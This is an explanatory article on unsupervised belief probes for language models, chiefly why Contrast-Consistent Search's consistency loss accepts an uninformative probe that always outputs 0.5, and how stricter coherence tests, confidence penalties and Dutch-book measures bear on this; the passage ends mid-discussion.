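# Why coherence alone accepts an uninformative belief probe, and what a confidence penalty adds

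## What is a belief probe, and why train one without labels?

A belief probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which researchers interpret as the probability that a piece of text is true. They train such probes to learn whether the model internally separates true statements from false ones, regardless of what text it produces.

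Most probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. A few methods instead use the laws of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the best known of these methods, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The laws of probability are not enough to pick out a useful probe, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement also obeys them. CCS therefore uses a training loss with two terms, one for consistency and one for confidence.

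### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

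A probe is separate from the language model and receives only the activation, not the text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. The task is easier with a language model because software can record every activation exactly, while a brain scanner averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point (Keller and Eisenmann).

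The probes in question are mostly linear. They have the form

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

where x is the text, φ(x) its activation, θ a list of weights as long as the activation, and b a single number. The product θ·φ(x) multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activation lies along one direction. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes that measurement into the range from 0 to 1:

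- σ(−2) ≈ 0.12
- σ(0) = 0.5
- σ(2) ≈ 0.88
- σ(4) ≈ 0.98

Doubling both θ and b makes a probe more confident without changing its answers. Each output stays on the same side of 0.5 but moves further from it, for instance from 0.88 to 0.98.

Training a probe with labels is simple. An algorithm adjusts θ and b until the outputs match the labels. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classifier trained this way, with some extra processing steps, that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Researchers still use labelled probes. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on ordinary factual statements, then applied them to statements about made-up companies and drugs to see whether extra training had led a model to represent those companies and drugs as real.

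*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) states the assumption behind the word "belief", which is that the probe's output should approximate the degree of belief that the model latently assigns to the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have anything that deserves the word. They would want a candidate representation to be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects. They would also want evidence that the model uses it in producing its output, which a good probe score does not establish.

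### Why labels may be missing or wrong

Burns and colleagues note that a language model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and that one trained to produce text people rate highly may make errors the raters cannot detect. A probe trained on the same people's judgements can make the same mistakes, and the problem gets worse as models take on work that people struggle to check.

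Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) measured one such gap in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time, while a language model given correct labels reached 80%. When prompted with the annotators' labels instead, the model scored well below 80%. The researchers had a record of who wrote each post, but for many questions people would like to ask an advanced model, there is no record of the correct answer.

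Labels also restrict a probe's training data to settled, unambiguous claims. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the truth of such claims tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners, so a probe may learn one of those properties instead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined some labelled probes whose training data contained no negated sentences. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when negations were added.

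We can check whether a probe is coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it is one or the other, so the probe's probabilities for "even" and "odd" must sum to 1. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that training without labels also avoids assuming that the model's truth-values agree with those of human annotators. This matters if the aim is to recover what the model represents, including its errors.

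### How CCS builds and reads a probe

CCS begins with yes–no questions and answers each of them both ways. "Are cats mammals?" gives a contrast pair:

- x+ is "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- x− is "Are cats mammals? No"

Exactly one of the two texts is true, and the method does not require a label for which one. Burns and colleagues ran both texts through a language model without changing its weights and recorded the activation at the last token, by default in the last layer.

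The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, but the difference in wording may well be larger. To remove the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues subtracted the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the mean "No" activation from each "No" activation.

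An example with invented numbers shows why the two groups need separate means. Suppose the word "Yes" adds 5 along some direction and "No" subtracts 5, while a true text adds 1 and a false text subtracts 1. Take one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no.

| Text | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | 6 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | −6 | −1 |
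| Are snakes mammals? Yes (false) | 4 | −1 |
| Are snakes mammals? No (true) | −4 | 1 |

Before centring, a probe along this direction gives every "Yes" a high output and every "No" a low one. Its two outputs for each question sum to 1, so it is perfectly consistent even though it only detects the last word. The mean of the "Yes" group is 5, and the mean of the "No" group is −5. Subtracting each group's mean from its own texts leaves the true texts at 1 and the false ones at −1. The mean over all four texts is 0, so subtracting that instead would change nothing.

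The example works because "Yes" is right half the time. If "Yes" were always right, all the "Yes" texts would share being true, and the subtraction would remove that too. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such unbalanced training sets, using solutions to school mathematics problems, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. CCS did significantly worse than on a balanced set when every training solution was correct. To their surprise, it did about as well or better when every solution was incorrect.

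Training then searches for a θ and b that score well on the consistency and confidence terms across all pairs. Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, again without using labels.

The finished probe gives two outputs for each question, and both bear on the same answer. If p(x+) is the probability that "Yes" is correct, then 1 − p(x−) should be that probability as well. Training only encourages the two to agree, so CCS takes their average:

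p̃ = ½[p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

If the probe outputs 0.85 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.25 for "Are cats mammals? No", the average is ½(0.85 + (1 − 0.25)) = 0.80. That is above 0.5, so the predicted answer is yes.

High outputs don't necessarily mean "true", however. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every output p into 1 − p. A pair of outputs 0.8 and 0.2 becomes 0.2 and 0.8, which still sums to 1 and is just as confident. Training therefore favors neither version, and CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Because all the answers flip together, one more bit of information is enough to identify the true group.

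Burns and colleagues suggest that one could, in principle, get that bit without labels. If two statements are in opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that contains this joint statement is the false one, provided the model can handle conjunctions. In their own tests, however, they scored the probe under both readings and reported the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%.

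### Coherence, accuracy, calibration and decisiveness

Four properties of a probe are easy to run together.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, define this as some single probability distribution yielding all of them. For example, a forecaster who gives 20% to warm rain and 30% to cold rain must give 50% to rain, and giving 60% would be incoherent whatever the weather turns out to be. CCS uses one such condition, negation consistency, which requires p(x+) and p(x−) to sum to 1.

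Accuracy is the share of questions a probe gets right. For CCS it depends only on whether the averaged output falls on the correct side of 0.5, so 0.51 and 0.99 count equally as a yes.

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the statements are true. If it gives 70% to each of a hundred statements, about seventy of them should be true.

Decisiveness is how far a probe's outputs are from 0.5. A convenient measure is the mean of |2p − 1| over the outputs p, which is 0 if every output is 0.5 and 1 if every output is 0 or 1. Nutter and colleagues use the same formula to measure how strongly a model prefers one item to another. Calculating it requires no facts about the world, and a decisive probe may be wrong. An indecisive output can also be correct. Hess and Levine observe that a 50% belief in heads is coherent, and for a fair coin it is the only correct belief.

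Four imaginary probes, applied to the same ten questions, show that a probe can have some of the properties without the others. The correct answer is "Yes" for five of the questions and "No" for the other five.

| Outputs for each pair | Correct answers | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | None given | Yes | Yes: half the statements at 0.5 are true | 0 |
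| 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 of 10 | Yes | Yes: 70% of the statements at 0.7 are true | 0.4 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 7 of 10 | Yes | No: 70% of the statements at 0.99 are true | 0.98 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 10 of 10 | No: the sum is 1.2 | No: all the statements at 0.9 are true | 0.6 |

The probe that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 gives the same answers as the one that outputs 0.7 and 0.3, so it gets the same three questions wrong. It is overconfident, but neither its accuracy nor its coherence shows this. The incoherent probe is the only one in the table that answers every question correctly.

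### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, completing stories and answering factual questions. They balanced the labels, so guessing would score 50%. They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, which are the answers the model gives without seeing worked examples. They also trained a supervised probe on the correct labels to serve as a ceiling.

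| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot answers | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% |

The means leave out one of the six models, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. "Calibrated" has a narrower meaning here than above. Burns and colleagues shifted the threshold between the two answers until the model gave each one half the time, which corrects a bias towards one answer but does not match probabilities to frequencies.

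The gain averaged four points but varied widely between models. With T5, CCS scored 71.5% against 58.8% for calibrated zero-shot answers, while with RoBERTa it did about two points worse. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, roughly halving the variation in accuracy, and it stayed accurate when each prompt began with a list of absurd questions and answers. For UnifiedQA, the model most affected by the list, zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a model retains knowledge when its output is false, because a list with correct answers had a similar effect. The strangeness of the added text may have caused the drop.

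In later tests, CCS worked well on some datasets and barely worked on others. Schouten and Bloem trained it from 30 random starting points on Llama-2-7b and recorded mean accuracies of 99% on statements about cities, 93% on Amazon reviews and 54% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A newer method without labels, from Wen and colleagues, searches for a consistent set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It performed as well as training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematics.

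All these figures are accuracies, so they measure how often the probe's answer was right, not whether an output of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, warn that CCS scores are not probabilities in the classical sense, because the scores of contradictory statements need not sum to 1. Burns and colleagues had listed calibrating the probabilities as an improvement for future work.

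## Why does a probe that always says 0.5 pass the consistency test?

CCS uses the consistency loss to check whether a probe's two outputs for a contrast pair sum to 1:

L = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² = [p(x+) + p(x−) − 1]²

Training tries to lower the average of this loss over all pairs. Burns and colleagues noted that the consistency loss has a degenerate solution, a probe that outputs 0.5 for both texts of every pair. Substituting those outputs gives

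L = [0.5 + 0.5 − 1]² = 0

A square cannot be negative, so no probe can score better.

### What the loss measures

Any two outputs that sum to 1 also score zero. Here are five possible pairs of outputs for "Are cats mammals?", where the correct answer is yes:

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Answer | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | No | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.04 |
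| 0.9 | 0.9 | None | 0.64 |

The confidently wrong outputs in the third row score better than the fourth row, which gives the right answer.

On a graph of p(x+) against p(x−), the coherent pairs form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with its midpoint at (0.5, 0.5). Hess and Levine proved that the consistency loss is twice the squared distance from a pair of outputs to this line. For example, the closest coherent pair to (0.9, 0.3) is (0.8, 0.2). Each output is off by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.02 and the loss is 0.04. Since the loss depends only on this distance, it is zero everywhere on the line, including the midpoint.

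Measuring the distance differently would not make this probe fail. Hess and Levine require any measure of incoherence to be zero whenever the probabilities are coherent, so 0.5 and 0.5 always get a perfect score. One of their alternatives, based on a measure from information theory called KL divergence, even gives smaller penalties to incoherent outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.55 and 0.55 get a penalty of about 0.01, while outputs of 0.95 and 0.15, which also sum to 1.1, get a penalty nearly three times as large.

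Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result about confident probes. For any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can assign p(x+) = 1 and p(x−) = 0 to the first group and the reverse to the second. Every pair sums to 1, so the loss is zero whatever the rule. The proof shows that such a probe exists as a function of the questions, but not that a linear probe could compute that function from the activations or that training would find it.

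The same problem affects a measure that Sadiekh and colleagues designed to evaluate probes after training. They paired safe statements with harmful opposites and answered each statement with both "Yes" and "No". Their Polar Consistency score compares outputs that should match, such as those for agreeing with the safe statement and rejecting the harmful one. In one of their examples, a probe that clearly separates the two statements scores 0.001, while four outputs of 0.5 would score exactly 0. Sadiekh and colleagues warn that the score may be insensitive when outputs are close to 0.5, and they also report a second score, which is 0.17 for the clear separation and would be 0.5 for the four outputs of 0.5.

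### Why training can stop at 0.5

The simplest trivial probe has θ = 0 and b = 0. It multiplies every entry of the activation by zero, so the sigmoid receives 0 and returns 0.5 for any text. If θ = 0 but b is not 0, the probe outputs a different constant, which the consistency loss penalises. For instance, a constant output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.64 per pair.

CCS adjusts θ and b by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair, the gradient of the consistency loss with respect to θ is

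2[p(x+) + p(x−) − 1] · [p(x+)(1 − p(x+))φ(x+) + p(x−)(1 − p(x−))φ(x−)]

If the outputs sum to 1, the first bracket is zero, so the whole gradient is zero. The gradient with respect to b is also zero for the same reason. A probe at θ = 0 and b = 0 therefore stays there, even if the activations contain a perfect truth direction.

Suppose that, after centring, true texts lie at 1 along some direction and false texts at −1. A probe that puts weight w on this direction outputs σ(w) for true texts and σ(−w) for false ones:

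- w = 0 gives 0.5 and 0.5
- w = 1 gives 0.73 and 0.27
- w = 4 gives 0.98 and 0.02

All three have zero loss, so nothing in the consistency loss encourages training to increase w.

Burns and colleagues started θ in a random direction with a length of 1, rather than at zero. Training can then reduce the consistency loss by turning θ towards a direction in which the two texts of each pair are opposites, or by shrinking θ and b. Shrinking eventually reduces the loss whichever way θ points. Once the outputs are close to 0.5, halving θ and b cuts the loss to about a quarter.

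The training algorithm also shrinks the weights directly. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) notes that CCS was trained with the algorithm's default weight decay of 0.01, which pulls weights towards zero at each step. At the learning rate Burns and colleagues used, a thousand steps would shrink the weights by only about 10%, which is too little to produce the trivial probe on its own. But when a probe's consistency loss is zero, nothing counteracts the decay.

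### Two routes to the trivial probe

A linear probe with b = 0 outputs 0.5 for a text exactly when θ·φ(x) = 0. Schouten and Bloem identify two ways this can happen for every training text. Either θ = 0, or θ is perpendicular to all the training activations and so lies in the null space of the data.

For an example of the second, take the questions about cats and snakes and suppose each activation has three entries. After centring, the first entry is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, the second entry is 2 for cats and −2 for snakes, and the third is the sum of the first two. The last three columns of the table give the outputs of three probes with different weights θ.

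| Text | Activation | θ = (1, 0, 0) | θ = (0, 1, 0) | θ = (1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | (1, 2, 3) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | (−1, 2, 1) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Are snakes mammals? Yes (false) | (−1, −2, −3) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Are snakes mammals? No (true) | (1, −2, −1) | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The first probe detects truth and has zero consistency loss. The second detects the animal and gives both answers to a question the same output, which the loss correctly penalizes with a value of 0.58. The third probe adds the first two entries and subtracts the third, which always gives 0. It also has zero loss, and multiplying its weights by 100 would not change any of its outputs.

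The third probe may not output 0.5 on a new question. If the two activations for a question about whales were (1, 3, 1) and (−1, 3, 1), it would output 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.73 for "No", which sum to 1.68. A probe with θ = 0 would still output 0.5.

If there are few enough questions, some direction must be perpendicular to every centred activation. With n questions, the n "Yes" activations sum to zero after centring, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions. The same is true of the "No" activations. Together they span at most 2n − 2 dimensions, which leaves a perpendicular direction whenever an activation has more than 2n − 2 entries. In the example, the activations from the two questions span at most two of the three dimensions.

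*Truth-value judgment in language models* describes having fewer data points than dimensions as quite common. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets. With one prompt per question, the activations would span at most 1,198 dimensions. Roger gives 4,096 as the number of dimensions in an activation from GPT-J, one of the models they tested, so the training activations would leave at least 2,898 dimensions unspanned. A random starting θ would have about 70% of its squared length in those dimensions. Plain gradient descent cannot change that part of θ, because every step is a weighted sum of training activations, but it can still reach the trivial probe by shrinking only the rest.

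However, Burns and colleagues usually trained on about nine differently worded prompts per question. That gives about 10,800 activations, which is too many to guarantee a null space. A null space is still guaranteed in their experiments with a single prompt and 64 or fewer pairs.

### Directions that barely vary

Fixing the length of θ and removing the null space from the data can block both routes. Schouten and Bloem did this, but probes trained on consistency alone were still much less accurate than CCS. One reason is that a direction can score well without being exactly perpendicular to the activations, as long as the activations hardly vary along it.

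Near zero, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 0.5 + z/4. If z+ and z− are the values of θ·φ(x) for the two texts, the consistency loss is therefore about (z+ + z−)²/16. The loss is small whenever z+ and z− are both small, whether or not they have opposite signs.

Compare two directions of the same length:

| Direction | z+ | z− | Outputs | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the two texts, unevenly | 3 | −2 | 0.953 and 0.119 | 0.005 |
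| Barely varies | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5025 and 0.5025 | 0.000025 |

The second direction has about 1/200 of the loss of the first, although it places both texts at the same point and so doesn't distinguish them. Schouten and Bloem conclude that high consistency means little along a direction with low variance. They argue for judging the size of z+ + z− relative to how much the activations vary along the direction. The first direction is clearly better by that standard.

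Consistency-only training finds directions of this kind. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews and compared them with the data's principal components, which are its directions of variation ranked from greatest to least. The probes trained only on consistency lay almost entirely outside the first few components. *Truth-value judgment in language models* proposes excluding degenerate solutions by requiring the two activations of each pair to differ by more than some minimum along θ. The minimum would have to be large enough to exclude near-trivial directions as well as exactly trivial ones.

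Outputs close to 0.5 can still be informative, because the size of the gap between p(x+) and p(x−) does not affect the answer. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) trained full CCS probes on two parts of UnifiedQA, the encoder, which reads the question, and the decoder, which produces the answer. On a set of yes–no questions, the decoder probe was 98% accurate even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, but it was only 52% accurate. Fry and colleagues suggest no longer treating CCS outputs as probabilities.

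A near-trivial probe may therefore be very accurate or useless, and a low consistency loss does not help to tell which.

### Is 0.5 a mistake?

It can be reasonable to give 0.5 to every statement, as someone might when answering yes–no questions in a language they cannot read. Hess and Levine suggest that a language model has beliefs about some claims if probes of its activations give nearly coherent probabilities, and that those beliefs may be uncertain. If a model considers a claim equally likely to be true or false, a good probe should output 0.5 for it.

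The trivial probe, with θ = 0, does not measure anything about the model. It outputs 0.5 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" whether it is attached to a model that represents the answer clearly or to one with random weights, so its output is not evidence that the model is uncertain. A useful probe might output 0.95 for that question and 0.5 for whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, because the activations differ. The consistency loss gives both probes the same score.

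## Would stricter coherence tests exclude the trivial answer?

CCS tests only negation consistency. Other laws of probability cover "and", "or" and lists of alternatives. Hess and Levine propose extending the consistency loss to any set of logically related statements, so that a probe would have to obey all these laws. Such a test can rule out 0.5 for every statement, but other answers that contain no information about the facts still pass.

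### Which laws 0.5 breaks

Suppose a probe outputs 0.5 for every sentence built from two statements, A and B, and for each of three options of which exactly one is true.

| Statements tested | Law | Result with 0.5 everywhere | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "not A" | The two sum to 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Yes |
| A, B, "A and B", "A or B" | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 | Yes |
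| A, "A and B", "A and not B" | P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) | 0.5 ≠ 0.5 + 0.5 | No |
| Three options | The three sum to 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | No |

Giving 0.5 to A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" is coherent because A and B could be equivalent. For example, if A is "the coin landed heads" and B is "the coin did not land tails", all four statements have a probability of 0.5 for a fair coin. But "A and not B" would then be impossible and should get 0.

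Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran tests of this kind on Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items with three possible labels each. In one group, the three labels are that a text implies a claim, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked Jev whether the label applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies.

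Answering 0.5 to all nine questions about an item would satisfy most of the coherence tests. Each label and its negation would sum to 1, and "not X" would get the same probability as "Y or Z". The answers would fail only the tests that add the probabilities of different labels. The three labels would sum to 1.5 instead of 1, and "Y or Z" would get 0.5 instead of the sum of Y and Z, which is 1.

Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. For a label and its negation, the sum differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average, so testing negation alone would have made Jev look more coherent than it was.

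### Coherent assignments are weighted averages

In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out exactly which sets of probabilities are coherent. The result is easiest to explain with possible worlds, which are the consistent ways of making each statement true or false. Two unrelated statements give four worlds, as *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013) illustrates. In this table, 1 means true and 0 means false:

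| World | A | B | A and B | A or B | A and not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each world gets a nonnegative weight, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, which is also the weighted average of the numbers in its column. According to de Finetti's theorem, a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when some choice of weights produces it.

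For instance, putting half the weight on "both true" and half on "neither true" gives a probability of 0.5 to A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", and 0 to "A and not B". No weights give 0.5 to all five. Whenever A is true, exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B" is true, so their probabilities add up to A's. If each were 0.5, A would have a probability of 1.

Hess and Levine draw the coherent probabilities for A, B and "A and B" as a solid with four corners, one for each world. The point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is halfway along the edge from "both true" to "neither true". A statement and its negation have only two worlds, so the solid shrinks to the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), where the consistency loss is zero.

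De Finetti also expressed coherence in terms of betting. In his setup, a person must buy or sell bets at prices equal to their stated probabilities, and each bet pays 1 if its statement is true. The probabilities are coherent if and only if no combination of bets guarantees that person a loss (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). A combination that does guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.

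A person who gives 0.5 to each of three options is open to a simple Dutch book. An opponent sells them a bet on each option for 0.5, collects 1.5, and pays out 1 on whichever option is true, for a profit of 0.5. This cannot happen to a coherent person. The opponent's average profit over the possible worlds, using the weights behind the person's probabilities, is always 0, so the profit cannot be positive in every world.

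### The uniform assignment

The simplest choice is to give every world the same weight. With two unrelated statements, each world gets 1/4, which produces these probabilities:

- A: 1/2
- "A and B": 1/4
- "A or B": 3/4
- "A and not B": 1/4

With three options, of which exactly one is true, each option gets 1/3 and its negation gets 2/3.

This uniform assignment is a weighted average of the possible worlds, so it passes every coherence test on these statements, however strict. Calculating it requires only a list of the worlds and no facts about cats or snakes. It gives 1/2 each to "cats are mammals" and "snakes are mammals", and 1/4 to both being true. Adding laws to a coherence test therefore moves the trivial answer from 0.5 to the uniform assignment.

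Hess and Levine describe the least decisive assignment as the one with the highest entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. When nothing restricts the weights, this is the uniform assignment. They suggest rewarding a probe for moving away from the least decisive assignment. This reward would replace the CCS confidence loss when there are more than two related statements.

The uniform assignment must use the same set of worlds for every question. Giving "the shirt is red" a probability of 1/2 in a yes–no question and 1/3 in a list of red, blue and green would be incoherent. Either set of worlds works if it is used for both questions.

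Unequal weights can be just as uninformative. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster puts all the weight on one world, so the forecasts are perfectly coherent.

### What a probe would need to read

The trivial probe with θ = 0 outputs the same number for every text, so it cannot produce the uniform assignment, which requires distinguishing "and" from "or".

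A probe may easily produce the uniform assignment. Suppose one entry of the activation is −1 for sentences that join two statements with "and", 1 for those that join them with "or", and 0 for simple statements. A probe with a weight of 1.1 on this entry and zero on all others, including any that represent truth, outputs σ(−1.1) ≈ 0.25, σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75 and σ(0) = 0.5, respectively. Centring the "and" sentences and the "or" sentences separately, as CCS does with "Yes" and "No", would remove this particular shortcut.

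To pass wider tests, the probe would have to output 1/8 for "A and B and C", but 1/2 for "A and A" and 0 for "A and not A". Some logical links also depend on what words mean. For example, "Paris is in France" implies "Paris is in Europe", so the first must not get a higher probability than the second. A probe that handled all of this would be good evidence that the language model represents how statements are related, but not that it represents which of them are true.

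Practical tests also cover only selected laws or small groups of statements, because full coherence is hard to check. Twenty unrelated statements already produce 1,048,576 worlds. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Hess and Levine also raise the possibility that a different measure of incoherence might discourage 0.5 by itself. Suppose the values a probe passes to the sigmoid contain random noise with variance S², independently for a statement and its negation. If the probe would assign the statement probability p without the noise, the expected value of their KL-based measure is about S²p(1 − p)/2. This is 0.125S² when p is 0.5 and 0.045S² when p is 0.9, so the confident probe scores better.

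The comparison assumes both probes have the same amount of noise. If the noise comes from the activations, it shrinks with θ and disappears at θ = 0, so the trivial probe gets a perfect score again.

### How coherent are language models?

Researchers have applied stricter coherence tests to the probabilities that language models state in their answers. These tests do not use probes, but their results show how uninformative answers would compare with those of real models.

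Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast the next day's return on a stock from its previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events made up of one, two or three of the ranges, such as "the return falls in range 1 or range 3". The models answered each question in a separate session. The study covered 100 combinations of stock and day, with 365,100 answers.

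Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence with a linear program, a standard method for optimizing a quantity under linear constraints. The program finds the bets that guarantee the largest profit whichever range the return falls in, with the total size of the bets limited to 1. This profit also equals the smallest d for which moving each probability by at most d could make the whole set coherent.

In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to their union, which should have been the sum, 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a bet on each range and sold a third of a bet on the union at those prices would make a profit of about 0.011 whatever the outcome.

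Average profits varied by a factor of about 100 between models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

We can work out how two uninformative forecasters would do on the same 14 questions:

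| Forecaster | Guaranteed profit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 models | 0.002 to 0.199 | 0.197 to 0.216 |
| 0.5 for every event | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 for each range, added up for combinations | 0 | 0.214 |

The forecaster that always answers 0.5 is less coherent than any of the models. The uniform forecaster is more coherent than all of them, although it ignores the stock's history. Its Brier score is 0.214 whatever happens, which is slightly better than the least accurate model's. The correlation between coherence and accuracy therefore holds among these 15 models but not among all possible forecasters.

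The models' coherence also depended on how the questions were asked. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when all 14 questions appeared in one prompt. Irrelevant remarks could increase its incoherence tenfold. One of the most damaging was a note that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability. According to this law, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by how likely each explanation is. In one item, news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

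0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked each model for all of these probabilities in separate calls, using 1,590 prompts per model. The residual is the gap between the model's direct answer and the answer calculated from its other probabilities. Potash measured it in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error in the direct answer.

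| Model | Mean residual | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The models did well on simpler tests. Their probabilities for the possible explanations usually summed to within 0.02 of 1, and their residuals were small when the item was a single calculation with every number given. The residuals were largest for claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words, where Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.80.

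Always answering 0.5 would give a mean residual of about 0.31, lower than Claude Haiku 5.5's. With two explanations, the residual is zero because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With three, the sum is 0.75 and the residual is 1.10, but only 25 of the 90 items in the mean have three explanations. Giving each of the three explanations 1/3 instead would reduce the mean to zero.

### Incoherence as a sign of error

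For a model that does use the evidence, a coherence test can reveal errors without an answer key. In every model Potash tested, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the truth. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less.

Part of this relationship is automatic, as Potash points out. If the direct answer and the calculated one are far apart, they cannot both be close to the truth. The residual does not show which is wrong. The direct answer was more often wrong for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the calculated one for Claude Haiku 5.5. Replacing direct answers with calculated ones would not have been a reliable fix, since the calculated answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

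Inferring accuracy from coherence is much weaker than the reverse, because two answers can agree and both be wrong. Extreme confidence makes agreement especially easy. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a model on questions that take two steps to answer. The model's confidence in the full answer should be no higher than its confidence in the second step once it has been told the result of the first.

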